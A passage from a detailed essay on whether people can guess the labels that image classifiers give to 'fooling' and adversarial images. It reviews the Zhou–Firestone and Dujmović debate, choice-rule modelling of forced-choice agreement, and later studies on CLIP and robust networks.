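| 4 | 99% | 5 of 8 | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 99% | 21 of 100 | 0.3% | 15.1% |
| 7 | 99% | 37 of 53 | 0.3% | 16.3% |

Most of the drop in Experiment 4, from 81% to 8.4%, which the post calls "exceptionally troubling", comes from the number of images. Someone who could truly match half of the static images would get five or more out of eight only 36% of the time, so the low figure doesn't show that people were guessing. It is still about 70 times the rate for blind guessers. The results for individual images are more informative because each image has 167 answers. Agreement was reliably above chance for 75% of the static images.

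Under the stricter count, agreement was still high in Experiment 1, where four people in five agreed with the network on at least two-thirds of the images. It was weak in Experiment 2, where the alternative label was the network's second choice. Fewer than a third of people and only 54.2% of images were reliably above chance. In Experiment 7, which used 3D objects, 44.3% of images were.

The post's percentages for people are probably a little too low. Its code removes people who did not finish, but it removes those who answered too quickly only in Experiment 4. Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar test in an early draft and found that 57.76% of people in Experiment 3a were reliably above chance, compared with 47.4% in the post. Their figure is 93 people out of 161. The post's figure fits 93 out of 196, which suggests that both analyses found the same 93 people and that the post's total includes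 35 more who answered too quickly.

The post also found that people in Experiment 5 answered "8" very often, and its author concluded that most of them had called every digit an 8. That habit would distort the scores, but it can't fully explain them. If nearly everyone had always answered 8, an image that the network labeled 3 would have drawn almost no matches, yet Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement on 73 of the 100 digits. It is safer to conclude that people had a strong preference for 8 but also a modest ability to spot the target digit, worth about five extra matches in 100.

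### Firestone's defence of the count

*eLife* published its reviews with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, which critiques Firestone's work. Firestone signed his review and said in it that he found the critique uncharitable.

He defends the count with an analogy. To test the claim that a diet is "totally" ineffective, you could measure the average weight loss of a group of dieters or count how many lost any weight. An average loss of 10% might come from a few people who lost a great deal while most gained a little. But if 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if each lost only a pound.

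A few people who do very well can raise mean agreement above chance even if everyone else guesses. In Experiment 3a, if 18% of people had matched 23 of the 48 images and the rest had guessed, mean agreement would still have been 10%, but only about 55% of people would have scored above chance. The reported 88% rules this out. Unlike the mean, the count therefore supports the claim that the ability to do better than chance is widespread, rather than limited to a few gifted or diligent people. It does not measure how much better than chance they do.

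In their draft, Dujmović and colleagues wrote that agreement in Experiment 3a "drops" from 88% to 57.76% when the test requires reliable agreement from each person. Firestone's second argument was that the baseline had dropped too, from 45% to 5% or less. The binomial formula gives 1.8%, because a guesser needs four matches to pass. A result of 58% when guessers would get 2% is at least as strong as one of 88% when they would get 45%. He was right about this, and Dujmović and colleagues deleted the passage and its table. They also withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound", to which all three reviewers had objected. In the published paper, they call the count a reasonable way to test whether agreement is above chance but a misleading way to measure how much agreement there is.

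His third argument is that Zhou and Firestone's conclusions still hold after the reanalysis, because the results of all eight experiments remain above chance on the measure their critics prefer. The conclusion that people do better than chance does hold, and Dujmović and colleagues accept it.

### What Zhou and Firestone claimed

The remaining disagreement is about wording. Firestone maintains only that the images are not generally "totally unrecognizable", and Nguyen's remark about an overstatement supports him. Dujmović and colleagues replied that they knew nothing of private correspondence and could judge only what was in print, where they found stronger language. Their main example is from Experiment 1, where Zhou and Firestone took the 98% count as a sign of "surprisingly universal agreement".

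They argue that a reader could take this to mean that 98 people in 100 will give an image the same label as the machine. Firestone answers that the paper never reported a "level of agreement" of nearly 90%, and that it gives the 74% immediately before the 98%. A careful reader of Experiment 1 would not be misled. But for the next seven experiments the paper prints only the counts, so a reader can't tell that the 88% in Experiment 3a goes with 10% agreement. "Universal" fairly describes how many people beat chance in Experiment 1, but not how often they agreed with the machine.

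The abstract's statement that human intuition "may be a surprisingly reliable guide" has the same difficulty, because only mean agreement measures how often a guide is right. Someone relying on one person's intuition would be right about three times in four when choosing between the machine label and a random foil, but only about one time in ten when choosing from 48 labels. Whether that is surprisingly reliable depends on what one expected, though it would surprise anyone who expected pure guesswork.

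They also disagree about whether Zhou and Firestone had already granted that people make educated guesses from surface features such as colour. Firestone says this was "exactly" his and Zhou's view, and quotes their remark that people may have relied on "very superficial commonalities". Dujmović and colleagues point out that the remark introduces Experiment 2, which tested that possibility and led Zhou and Firestone to conclude that people appreciate "deeper features". The printed paper supports Dujmović and colleagues on this point. Zhou and Firestone also say that people and networks may both be "playing along" by picking the most suitable label, but that leaves open whether colour or something deeper makes a label suitable. Neither the count nor the mean can show which it is, since both record only whether the answers matched.

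Dujmović and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues originally claimed only that "it is possible" to produce totally unrecognisable images. A single unreadable picture would prove that, and Dujmović and colleagues take the images on which people scored at or below chance as proof enough. This is a fair reading of the sentence in the abstract but a generous reading of the whole paper, because the caption to its opening set of patterned and static pictures calls them all "unrecognizable to humans". Zhou and Firestone's results count against that caption, since people beat chance on most of the patterned images and on all eight of the static ones tested.

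## How the answer options change agreement

People chose the machine's label for the same 48 patterned images 74% of the time when they had two options and 10% when they had 48, so the answer options must account for most of the gap. In a forced choice, people pick whichever option fits best, even if none fits well. The score therefore measures how well the machine's label fits the picture compared with the other options. Someone who sees a fluorescent orange curve may prefer "volcano" to "bagel" without believing that the picture shows a volcano, and may hesitate if the other option is "table lamp".

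### The Luce choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a formula for such choices in a 1959 book that Decision Science News calls very influential:

probability of picking option i = w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Each option has a positive weight w, which here represents how strongly the picture resembles what the label names. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the rule is equivalent to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into confidences. The raw scores are the logarithms of the weights. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) used the rule to model how people sort photographs into birds and planes, and calculated the resemblance from features learned by a CNN.

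For example, with made-up weights of 3 for the machine label and 1 for each random foil, people would pick the machine label 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time when there are two options, 3/(3 + 3) = 50% when there are four, and 3/(3 + 47) = 6% when there are 48, although the picture resembles the label equally strongly in all three cases. If competitive foils, which share visible features with the picture, replace the random ones and each has a weight of 2.5, agreement with four options falls to 3/(3 + 7.5), or about 28.6%.

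| Options | Foils | Illustration | Observed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random | 75% | 74.2% | Zhou and Firestone, 1 |
| 4 | Random | 50% | 49.8% | Dujmović and colleagues, 1 |
| 48 | All the other labels in the set | 6% | 10.1% | Zhou and Firestone, 3a |
| 4 | Competitive | 28.6% | 28.5% | Dujmović and colleagues, 1 |

The weight of 3 was chosen to fit the two-option result, and the weight of 2.5 to fit the last row. The 50% for four random options is a prediction, and it is very close to what Dujmović and colleagues observed.

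The rule predicts 6% agreement with 48 options, but people matched the machine label more often than that. A few very readable images would explain this. Suppose that two of the 48 pictures, such as the chain-link fence, resemble their labels so strongly that the machine label has a weight of 300. People would match those two about 86% of the time, even with 48 options, which would raise the average from 6% to 9.4%. The two-option average would rise only from 75% to 76%, because people were already picking the machine label for most pictures. A two-option test can therefore show whether a picture faintly resembles its label, but it can't distinguish a fairly readable picture from an obvious one.

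The rule is an approximation. It assumes that a new option takes votes from all the others in proportion to their shares, which fails when two options are nearly the same. If "acoustic guitar" were added to a list containing "electric guitar", it would probably take most of its votes from "electric guitar". The illustration also gives all ordinary images the same weights, although the weights differ between real images.

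### Ten images with tempting foils

Dujmović and colleagues tested the effect of the foils in their Experiment 1. They recruited 200 fluent English speakers through Prolific, an online research platform, and showed each person ten of the 48 patterned images, one at a time, with four labels underneath. A network had classified all 48 images with more than 99% confidence.

Half of the people saw the machine label with three labels picked at random on each trial from the set of 48. The other half saw it with three competitive foils from the full list of 1,000 ImageNet labels. The researchers chose these foils by eye because they seemed to share a visible feature with the picture. The image that the network labelled "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, and its four options were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". The researchers avoided foils that were close in meaning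 to the machine label, so "parallel bars" was an option for the "baseball" image but "basketball" was not.

People matched the machine label on 49.8% of the images with random foils, but on only 28.5% with competitive foils. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 26% to 31%, so agreement was still reliably above the 25% expected from blind guessing, but only slightly.

Scores in the competitive group also varied less from person to person than they would if all ten images were equally hard. Their standard deviation was 11.7 percentage points, compared with about 14.3 if each person had an independent 28.5% chance of matching the machine label on each image. Scores vary less when most people match the label on some images and almost nobody does on others, because everyone then ends up with a similar total. The 28.5% average therefore probably combines images that people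 could still match with images for which they preferred one of the competitive foils.

Firestone asked in his review whether the researchers had picked images they expected to show low agreement. Dujmović and colleagues answered that they had drawn the ten images at random and then checked that none was as obvious as the chain-link fence. In Zhou and Firestone's "What is this?" experiment, people had matched the machine label on 7.9% of the trials with these ten images, compared with 10.0% for all 48, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of images does not explain the drop from 49.8% to 28.5%, because both groups saw the same ones.

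### Educated guesses

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people make educated guesses. They argue that people use a visible feature, such as an orange curve, to rule out labels for things that are neither orange nor curved, and then guess among the rest. People can often rule out one or two options when the foils are random, but hardly any when the foils are competitive.

In a simple version of this account, people can rule out any given random foil 48% of the time, the rate needed to produce 74% agreement with two options, and they guess blindly among the rest. They would then match the machine label 46% of the time with four random options and 4% of the time with 48. With competitive foils, they would match it 25% of the time because they could rule out nothing. The observed figures are 49.8%, 10.1% and 28.5%, respectively. Ruling out foils explains most of the agreement, but agreement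 was slightly higher than predicted in every case, so people must have had some preference for the machine label over the other plausible labels, at least on a few images.

Dujmović and colleagues also argue that the choice of foils should not matter if people can think like the machine, because the network chooses its label from all 1,000, including the competitive ones, with more than 99% confidence. At 99% confidence, the machine label weighs at least 99 times as much as any other label, so the network would choose it over any foil. People's choices fit a weight of about 1.2 for the machine label relative to a competitive foil. This is good evidence that people can't see why the network is so confident, but it is a demanding test of whether they have any insight into the network. Someone could have a rough but useful idea of what the network responds to and still be unable to choose between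 "volcano" and "table lamp".

The wording of the options may matter too. One of the ten machine labels was "lesser panda", an unfamiliar name for the red panda. In a later experiment with the same ten labels, people seldom chose "lesser panda" for its image. Firestone suggested that they didn't know the name, and predicted that they would have done better with "red panda", because the picture has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people also did badly on images with familiar labels such as "cheetah" and "soccer ball". They added that if the word "red" raised agreement, that would support their view that people match colours. Both could be right, since people can't make an educated guess about a word they don't know.

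### The network's second choice as a foil

When the only other option was the label the network ranked second, people still picked the label it ranked first 62% of the time. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that people notice "deeper features" than colour.

Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the network's second choice is a hard foil. The network usually has more than 99% confidence in its first choice, leaving less than 1% for all the other labels combined, so its second choice is not necessarily the wrong label that people find most plausible.

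The second label can fit an image well despite its low confidence, because softmax exaggerates moderate gaps between raw scores. "Pretzel" got hardly any confidence but is still an excellent foil for "bagel". The better reason to doubt that the second label is a strong foil is that the ranking comes from the network. That ranking predicts which foils will tempt people only if people and the network judge resemblance similarly, which the experiment was meant to test.

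The Luce rule allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of foil. If a random foil has a weight of 1, the 74% in Experiment 1 gives the machine label a weight of about 2.9. The 62% in Experiment 2 then gives the network's second choice a weight of about 1.8. The competitive foils weigh about 2.5, so with only two options, people would pick the machine label over a competitive foil about 54% of the time. The second choice was therefore a harder foil than a random label but an easier one than a label a person had picked to fit the image. These estimates combine results from different sets of images, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers.

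People can prefer "bagel" to the network's second choice because "bagel" better matches the picture's colour or outline. When researchers matched the answer options on such features, most of the preference disappeared. This weakens the inference that people agree with the network because of deeper features.

### Firestone's objections

Firestone's main complaint about the competitive foils was that they are "almost a form of 'double-dipping'", which in statistics means using the same data to select something and then to test it. The people who selected the foils picked labels that seemed to them to fit the pictures, and then found that other people thought so too. The low score may therefore partly measure how well people agree with each other.

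Dujmović and colleagues called the reviewer "entirely correct" about this danger and said they had reduced it by leaving out foils related in meaning to the machine label. This stops people from confusing a baseball with a basketball, but people still chose the foils by looking at the pictures. In a later experiment, they asked 20 other people to suggest three labels for each image and used the suggestions as a guide to the foils. This makes the foils depend less on the researchers' judgement, though they still come from human viewers.

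How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that people can tell which of the 1,000 labels the network chose, then it is fair for anyone to search for other labels that fit the picture just as well. Three such labels are enough to show that the picture does not single out the machine label for people. If the question is how often people would agree with the network when choosing from the whole list, the hand-picked foils are a biased sample of that list, and the 28.5% does not estimate that rate. Dujmović and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that agreement would be close to chance with all 1,000 labels. In the same reply, they say it would be "much lower" than with random foils, because people would spread their answers over the competing labels.

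Firestone also pointed out that agreement stayed above chance even with the competitive foils, and that Zhou and Firestone never claimed people would rank the machine label first out of 1,000 labels. He added that their Experiment 2 had already shown that agreement falls when the foils are more competitive, and that they deserved credit for this.

He is right about all three facts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether people would agree with the network if they decided under the same conditions, not to discredit Zhou and Firestone. They think this question matters for knowing whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. The result does not contradict Firestone's modest claim that the images are not totally unrecognisable. But it does count against the conclusion of Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 2, that people's agreement with the network comes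 from something more specific than a shared colour or curve.

### What a fairer test would need

Agreement is higher in forced-choice tasks when the foils are random than when they are competitive. In Experiment 1 of Dujmović and colleagues, two groups saw the same images and chose from the same number of options, but agreement was 21 percentage points higher with random foils. It is harder to justify saying that random foils "inflate" agreement, because that implies there is a correct level, and every level depends on the options offered.

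The full list of 1,000 labels is the obvious candidate for a fair set, because the network chooses from it. With the weights in the illustration, people would pick the machine label from this list 0.3% of the time, three times the rate from guessing. Raw agreement would be tiny almost regardless of what people see, so the machine label's popularity rank would be more informative. In Experiment 3a, it ranked 9th of 48 on average. If the rest of the ImageNet list is similar to those 48 labels, roughly 170 of the 1,000 would be more popular than the machine label.

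Choosing among all 1,000 labels is difficult. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes an interface that showed people a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 labels, with related labels next to each other, and let them pick up to five. Untrained people found this extremely difficult even with ordinary photographs. The organisers relied mainly on expert annotators, who first practised on a few hundred images. A few trained people could label fooling images this way, but 200 casual online participants could not.

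A shorter list of options would be easier to use, provided that a fixed rule generates it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) built such lists for photographs by combining the top five labels from each of ten networks with the official label, then asked people which labels fitted the image. For a fooling image, the networks' labels would supply wrong options that no researcher had picked, and a separate group of viewers could add the labels that tempt people. Using only one of these sources would bias the list towards either the networks' labels or people's.

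In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two classifiers label differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". They asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' labels. All four classifiers in these pairs had been trained to resist small perturbations. People agreed with each classifier between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

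Those four figures had to average about 50%, because every answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree. No classifier did clearly better than the others, although one that chose as people do could have matched them more than 85% of the time. Another 17 classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison and matched people 61% to 73% of the time. The pictures contain object-like shapes and so are not fooling images, but the design would suit fooling images well. AlexNet and GoogLeNet disagree about most of each other's fooling images, so there would be plenty of pairs of labels, and the researchers would avoid double-dipping.

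Another improvement would be to let people reject every option. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) asked people to judge up to eight labels for a photograph separately, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A viewer could then answer "no" to all four labels for the orange curve, or "maybe" to all of them. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, added a "cannot tell" button to a list of labels, in a study of pictures altered to be very hard for people to recognise, though a network still labels them correctly. Only five people took part in the pilot, so its results are weak evidence, but the button separates failing to recognise a picture from choosing the wrong label. Reznik and colleagues kept the forced choice and asked people whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing, which gives some of the same information.

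The most demanding test would be to ask people to name the image in their own words. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a match, such as whether "fire" is close enough to "volcano" or "dog" to "golden retriever". Dujmović and colleagues did something similar when they asked 20 people to suggest three names for each of 20 images, but they used the names only to choose foils. Free naming would be a good test of whether people see the object in the picture, but a poor test of whether they can predict a classifier's labels, because the classifier chooses from a fixed list.

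## Which images people can and cannot read

Nguyen and colleagues evolved several fooling images for each label, and the network was equally confident in each. People are less consistent and may agree with the network's label for one image but reject it for another with the same label. After their test of competitive foils, Dujmović and colleagues ran four more experiments to find out which images people can read.

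### Two pictures with one label

For a few categories, such as chain-link fences, people had agreed with the network very often, so the network might have learned those categories in a human-like way. If it had, people should agree with it about equally often on any image the search produced for the same category. Experiment 2 tested this.

The researchers used the ten labels from their first experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterned images for each label, and 100 people chose which of the five looked most like the named object and which looked least like it. Two new groups of 100 then did the main task. For each label, one group saw the image with the most "most like" votes, and the other saw the image with the most "least like" votes. Everyone chose from four labels, three of them picked at random from Zhou and Firestone's 48, so blind guessing would be right 25% of the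 time.

People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best images and reliably less often than chance on the worst. The published test statistics imply averages of roughly 55% and 15%, if people's scores varied about as much as in Experiment 1. When the alternative labels are random, a score below chance means that people found an arbitrary label more fitting than the network's. In their reply to reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues report that 75% of people matched the label "tile roof" to the picture in Experiment 1, but only about 17% matched it to a different picture from the same category.

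In an earlier version of the study, the researchers picked the best and worst images themselves. At the reviewers' suggestion, they then polled a separate group and got the same result.

Firestone objected that anyone who looks for unreadable images will find some. He thought the important question was what the search tends to produce, and he and Zhou had already predicted a mixture. He also pointed out that the best and worst images together were above chance. This still holds for the published experiment, where the midpoint of 55% and 15% is 35%. Dujmović and colleagues answered that they had never called all the images undecipherable, and only wanted to know whether agreement on a category holds when the picture changes.

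It clearly doesn't survive for many of the ten categories. But a poll that picks out the extremes makes the spread look as wide as possible, and the main task left out the three images in between, so the experiment doesn't show how readable a typical fooling image is. The results also don't rule out a partial overlap. A network may respond to several cues for "tile roof", only some of which mean anything to people, and the search keeps whichever cue raises the confidence. People would then be able to read some of the pictures but not others.

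### Images that fool a digit classifier

Zhou and Firestone tested altered handwritten digits, but not the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved from scratch to fool LeNet, the MNIST classifier. Dujmović and colleagues thought these evolved images looked completely uninterpretable. Their Experiment 3 compared four sets of ten images, with one patterned set and one static set each for ImageNet and MNIST. Each person saw all four sets and chose from the same ten labels for every image in a set, so chance was 10%. The researchers excluded two people who answered in under half a second on average, which left 198 in the analysis.

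People matched the machine label on about 26% of the ImageNet images. On the patterned MNIST images they matched it 13.53% of the time, which is reliably above chance but amounts to about one extra match in every 28 images. On the static MNIST images they matched it 10.43% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Firestone said the result for the patterned digits supported his view, because people had deciphered images that the researchers themselves found uninterpretable. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people preferred certain answers. Across the 20 MNIST images, 16.8% of answers were "0" and 14.26% were "1", and "0" was the most popular answer for six images. When they allowed for this preference by analysing only 16 of the 20 images, average agreement was 10.2%, which they called exact chance.

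But the preference can't explain the surplus. Each set had one image per digit, so a person who answers "0" every time matches one image in ten, the same as someone guessing at random. Leaving out the images labelled 0 and 1 also changes the baseline. If 31% of the answers are "0" or "1", the other 69% are spread over eight digits, so people who ignored the pictures would match about 8.6% of the remaining 16 images, slightly less than the observed 10.2%. Firestone is right that people got something from these images, but it was too little for anyone to predict LeNet's answers.

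This may be because LeNet is so easy to fool that the search ended before anything resembling a digit appeared. Firestone also noted that researchers seldom present networks trained on MNIST as models of human vision, so a failure here weakens the comparison between people and networks less than a failure on ImageNet would.

In the ImageNet half of this experiment, people seldom chose "lesser panda". Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that familiar labels also did badly, and argued that people at least know what a panda is, which is enough to tell it from a centipede or a stopwatch. But someone who pictures a black-and-white giant panda has a good reason to reject an image with a red patch in the middle, so a half-familiar name could mislead more than an unknown one. This affects only one label in ten, so even if agreement on that image rose from 10% to 60%, the average for its set would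 rise by five points.

### Static that follows the network's gradient

For Experiment 4, Dujmović and colleagues made their own fooling images that looked like static. They started with random pixels. A gradient method then calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's score for a chosen label, and moved all the values a step in the direction that increased it. They repeated this until the network gave the label more than 99% confidence. Half of the images fooled AlexNet and half fooled ResNet-18, a later CNN.

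The task resembled Zhou and Firestone's test of static. Each of 200 people saw three of these images beside five photographs of, for example, a robin, and chose the image that contained a robin. People scored at chance (one in three) for both networks, and did not reliably beat chance on any single image.

With 200 answers per image, about 40% of the choices for an image would need to be correct for it to pass such a test, so the test could have missed a faint resemblance on one image. A faint resemblance across all the images would have shown up in the average, and it didn't. Firestone called this experiment the paper's most interesting contribution and accepted that it "really does show chance-level classification".

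People had beaten chance on the evolved static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment. The difference probably comes from how the programs made the images. The gradient method does not need the object-like patch that often appears in evolved static, because it can spread small changes over the whole picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If a small change to each one added just 0.0001 (a made-up figure) to the raw score for "robin", the total gain would be 15 points, more than enough for 99% confidence, and a viewer would have nothing in particular to look at.

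### Images that fool ten networks at once

People who can't tell how AlexNet labels its fooling images may do no worse than another network would. The reviewers raised this problem and asked, for example, how well ResNet-18 would label the images made for AlexNet. If one network can't match another's labels, chance-level guessing by people is weak evidence that people and networks see differently.

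Dujmović and colleagues agreed with this point and addressed it with a new experiment on images that transfer between networks. From 10,000 images that Nguyen had evolved in ten separate runs, they chose 20 to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence (median 92.61%). The ten networks included AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. One of the researchers also removed images that looked like straightforward pictures of the labelled object.

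As in Experiment 1, 100 people chose between the machine label and three random foils, and another 100 chose between the machine label and three competitive ones. Agreement with the machine label was well above the 25% expected by chance with random foils, and slightly but reliably below it with competitive foils. The test statistics imply averages of roughly 45% and 22%, close to the 49.8% and 28.5% in Experiment 1, whose images the researchers had not selected for transfer between networks. Images that fool ten networks are therefore no easier for people to read than images that fool one.

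Dujmović and colleagues also calculated how often two randomly chosen people or networks gave the same answer. Two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. Two people agreed with each other more often than a person agreed with a network.

The agreement between networks is high because the researchers selected for it. If nine networks out of ten give the same label, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so the figure could not have been lower than 80%. The 10% agreement between a network and a person looks too low for this experiment. People chose the label shared by nearly all the networks on roughly 22% of trials, which would put that agreement at about 20%. Agreement between people also has a minimum, because two people choosing from the same four options have at least a 25% chance of matching, even if everyone is guessing.

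The contrast is still real, but part of it may arise because all ten networks learned from ImageNet, with the same photographs and the same 1,000 labels. The reviewers also asked how networks trained on other image collections would label the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues did not test this, but conceded that the different visual experience of people and networks may account for some of the disagreement.

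### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone had made a prediction about which images people should be able to read. Their "knowable noise" conjecture holds that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the machine label, provided that three conditions are met:

- the noise is visible to a physical sensor, such as the eye;
- the image is robust and transferable, so that it keeps its effect when someone rotates or resizes it, and on other networks;
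- the network under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

They had in mind attacks such as a colourful sticker that looks rather like a toaster and makes networks label a nearby banana "toaster". They also suggested that shared visual features may explain why adversarial images transfer. Firestone quotes Nguyen as writing, after reading the experiments, that he now had a stronger intuition that people can decipher robust and transferable images "very well".

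The table sets the four experiments by Dujmović and colleagues against the three conditions.

| Images | Visible noise | Transferable | Network as accurate as people | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least typical patterned images | Yes | Unknown | No, AlexNet mislabels 42.6% of test photographs | Below chance with random foils |
| Images that fool LeNet | Yes | Unknown | Only on digits | 13.53% and 10.43%, chance 10% |
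| Gradient-made static | Static yes, the changes to it doubtful | Unknown | No for AlexNet, closer for ResNet-18 | Chance |
| Images shared by ten networks | Yes | Yes, between networks | Varies, closer for the later networks | Above chance with random foils, below with competitive foils |

Most of these results provide little evidence about the conjecture, because the images fail at least one condition. The exception is Experiment 5, whose images are plainly visible and transfer between networks, although the researchers did not check whether they still fool networks when rotated.

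Whether the conjecture holds depends on what it means for an image to resemble the machine label. It holds if the image only has to fit that label better than a random one, but fails if people have to prefer the machine label to other labels that fit the picture. The word "tend" also leaves room for exceptions, and the researchers removed images that simply depicted the labelled object, which would have supported the conjecture best. The result does count against the idea that transfer makes an image more readable, and Nguyen's "very well" is too strong for these 20 images.

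Research on perturbed images has found a closer link between transfer and readability. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) displayed the changes that an attack makes to a photograph as a separate image. The changes calculated for a single network look like noise. For each of 200 photographs, the researchers then averaged 2,700 sets of changes, calculated for 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network.

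The averaged changes often showed a recognisable outline of the photographed object, such as a shark or a frog. Twelve people labelled each batch of 50, choosing from 20 labels. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each batch, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged changes also fooled other networks much more often. Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the original photographs, but only 63.3% after changes calculated for one network and 13.2% after averaged changes of the same size.

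Here, people recognize the photographed object, not the network's wrong label. The averaged changes work largely by cancelling the object out, so they look like its negative. People can therefore recognize something in an image without getting any clue to the network's label.

The conjecture is about the machine label, for which Menn and colleagues offer only examples that they judged themselves. When they pushed an image of a hen towards "cock", the changes, averaged across networks, made its crest larger and redder. Pushing a Siamese cat towards "tiger" gave it orange fur and clearer stripes. This worked for closely related categories, but for distant ones, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed between networks and tended to cancel out in the average.

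Averaging over 270 networks may explain why they found a link that Experiment 5 did not, because it removes what is peculiar to each network and leaves what the networks share. Choosing images that happen to fool ten networks does not remove those peculiarities from the images, and what the ten networks share may be a cue specific to ImageNet.

### The limits of eyes and screens

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, because of the limits of eyes and screens. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person sees them on a screen, through an eye with limited resolution and contrast sensitivity. Many such changes never reach the eye, because a typical screen shows 256 levels of each primary colour, and a change of less than half a level disappears when the computer rounds the value. Some attacks also use pixel values outside the range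 that an image can hold.

According to the acuity argument, if people fail for these reasons, their failure reflects the limits of eyes and monitors and is very weak evidence about how people recognise objects. A network with sharper input could use the same concepts as a person and still react to things that the person cannot see, so the failure does not show that their concepts differ.

Dujmović and colleagues gave two replies. First, a single algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images, as in Experiment 2, so it would be odd if the network relied on invisible details only in the images that people failed on. Second, many attacks use changes that anyone can see, such as shifting the colours of a photograph or showing a familiar object in an unusual pose. They conclude that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

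Firestone accepted that the acuity argument fails for the patterned images but maintained that it still applies to the static in Experiment 4. He pointed to perturbations built with a model of the eye, which people find easier to read. The replies leave the question open for Experiment 4, because Experiment 2 used only patterned images, and the existence of visible attacks doesn't show that the attack used on the static was one of them. Viewers could see the static, but the network may have labeled it a "robin" because of adjustments to each pixel that were too slight to see.

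The work on averaged changes suggests that visibility is only part of the problem. Menn and colleagues rescaled the changes to make them easier to see, but those calculated for a single network still looked like noise. With these changes, VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, picked the photographed object from 20 labels 5.5% of the time, about the rate for guessing, compared with 56% for the averaged changes. The same may be true of the static in Experiment 4, in which case people failed because the pattern was peculiar to one network, and seeing it more clearly would not have helped.

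Researchers could easily check this because the program started from a known random image. They could subtract that image from the finished one, increase the contrast of what remains and ask people to label the result. If people recognised a robin, Firestone would be right about the static. If they didn't, the next step would be to show the result to other networks, because a pattern that neither people nor other networks can read is poor evidence of a general difference between people and networks.

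### Fooling images for newer models

No published experiment from 2023 to 2026 appears to have tested whether people can guess the labels of fooling images made for contrastive image-text models, vision-language models or adversarially trained networks. The closest studies either did not test people or used other kinds of images.

Contrastive image-text models such as CLIP have no fixed list of labels. They turn a picture and a caption each into a list of numbers and score how closely the two lists match. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for single images that match many captions. At each step, their program finds the caption that fits the image worst and adjusts the image to fit it better.

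CLIP gave the Mona Lisa a score of 0.32 for its own title, while random noise usually gets between 0.13 and 0.18 for the titles of famous paintings. One image that started as noise scored about 0.54 for each of ten such titles, higher than the Mona Lisa, *The Starry Night* and all the others scored for their own. Another image, made for 25 ImageNet labels, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs with those labels. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same family, were also vulnerable.

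Freiberger and colleagues say that people cannot recognise the images that started as noise, but they did not test this with viewers. The argument over the 2014 images began the same way. The usual forced-choice test would not work well here, because an image that fits "Mona Lisa" and "The Scream" equally well has no single machine label to guess. A researcher could instead ask whether people prefer the captions the image was made to match over other captions.

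Borji used CLIP in place of human viewers to judge the altered pictures from the study with the "cannot tell" button. At the strongest setting, CLIP identified 24% of the small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and 33% of the ImageNet ones, where guessing would give 10%. This suggests that most of the recognisable content had gone. But CLIP can score a meaningless pattern higher than the Mona Lisa, so its results can't replace a test of people.

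Adversarially trained networks learn from perturbed images with correct labels, which makes them harder to fool with small changes. Reznik and colleagues compared four such classifiers with people. On pictures designed to make other pairs of networks disagree, all four predicted people's choices better than chance, though other viewers predicted them better. When the analysis also accounted for how strongly each network preferred its label and how certain people felt, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people.

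*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs that fooled a state-of-the-art network often fooled people too. One participant said the attack had made pictures confusing, for example by blurring part of the object into the background. This suggests that people can see the changes, as the first condition of the conjecture requires. But these images began as ordinary photographs, and a person who no longer recognises the original object does not necessarily see the object named by the network's label.

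## Tests with photographs, pixel fragments and network-matched images

A search program makes every part of a fooling image, so people may misread these images only because they have never seen anything like them. Other studies start from photographs of ordinary objects. Some use unedited photographs that networks mislabel, some keep only a few of a photograph's pixels, and some build a new image that produces the same activity inside a network as a photograph.

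With the unedited photographs, people mostly predicted a network's answer, as they had in Zhou and Firestone's experiments. With pixel fragments and network-matched images, they named the object themselves, and the experimenters compared their answers with the object in the original photograph. Someone who is good at naming objects may still be bad at predicting a network's labels, because prediction takes some insight into the network. For example, a person might easily see that a photograph shows a bird casting a shadow but not guess that a network labels it "sundial".

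### Photographs that networks get wrong

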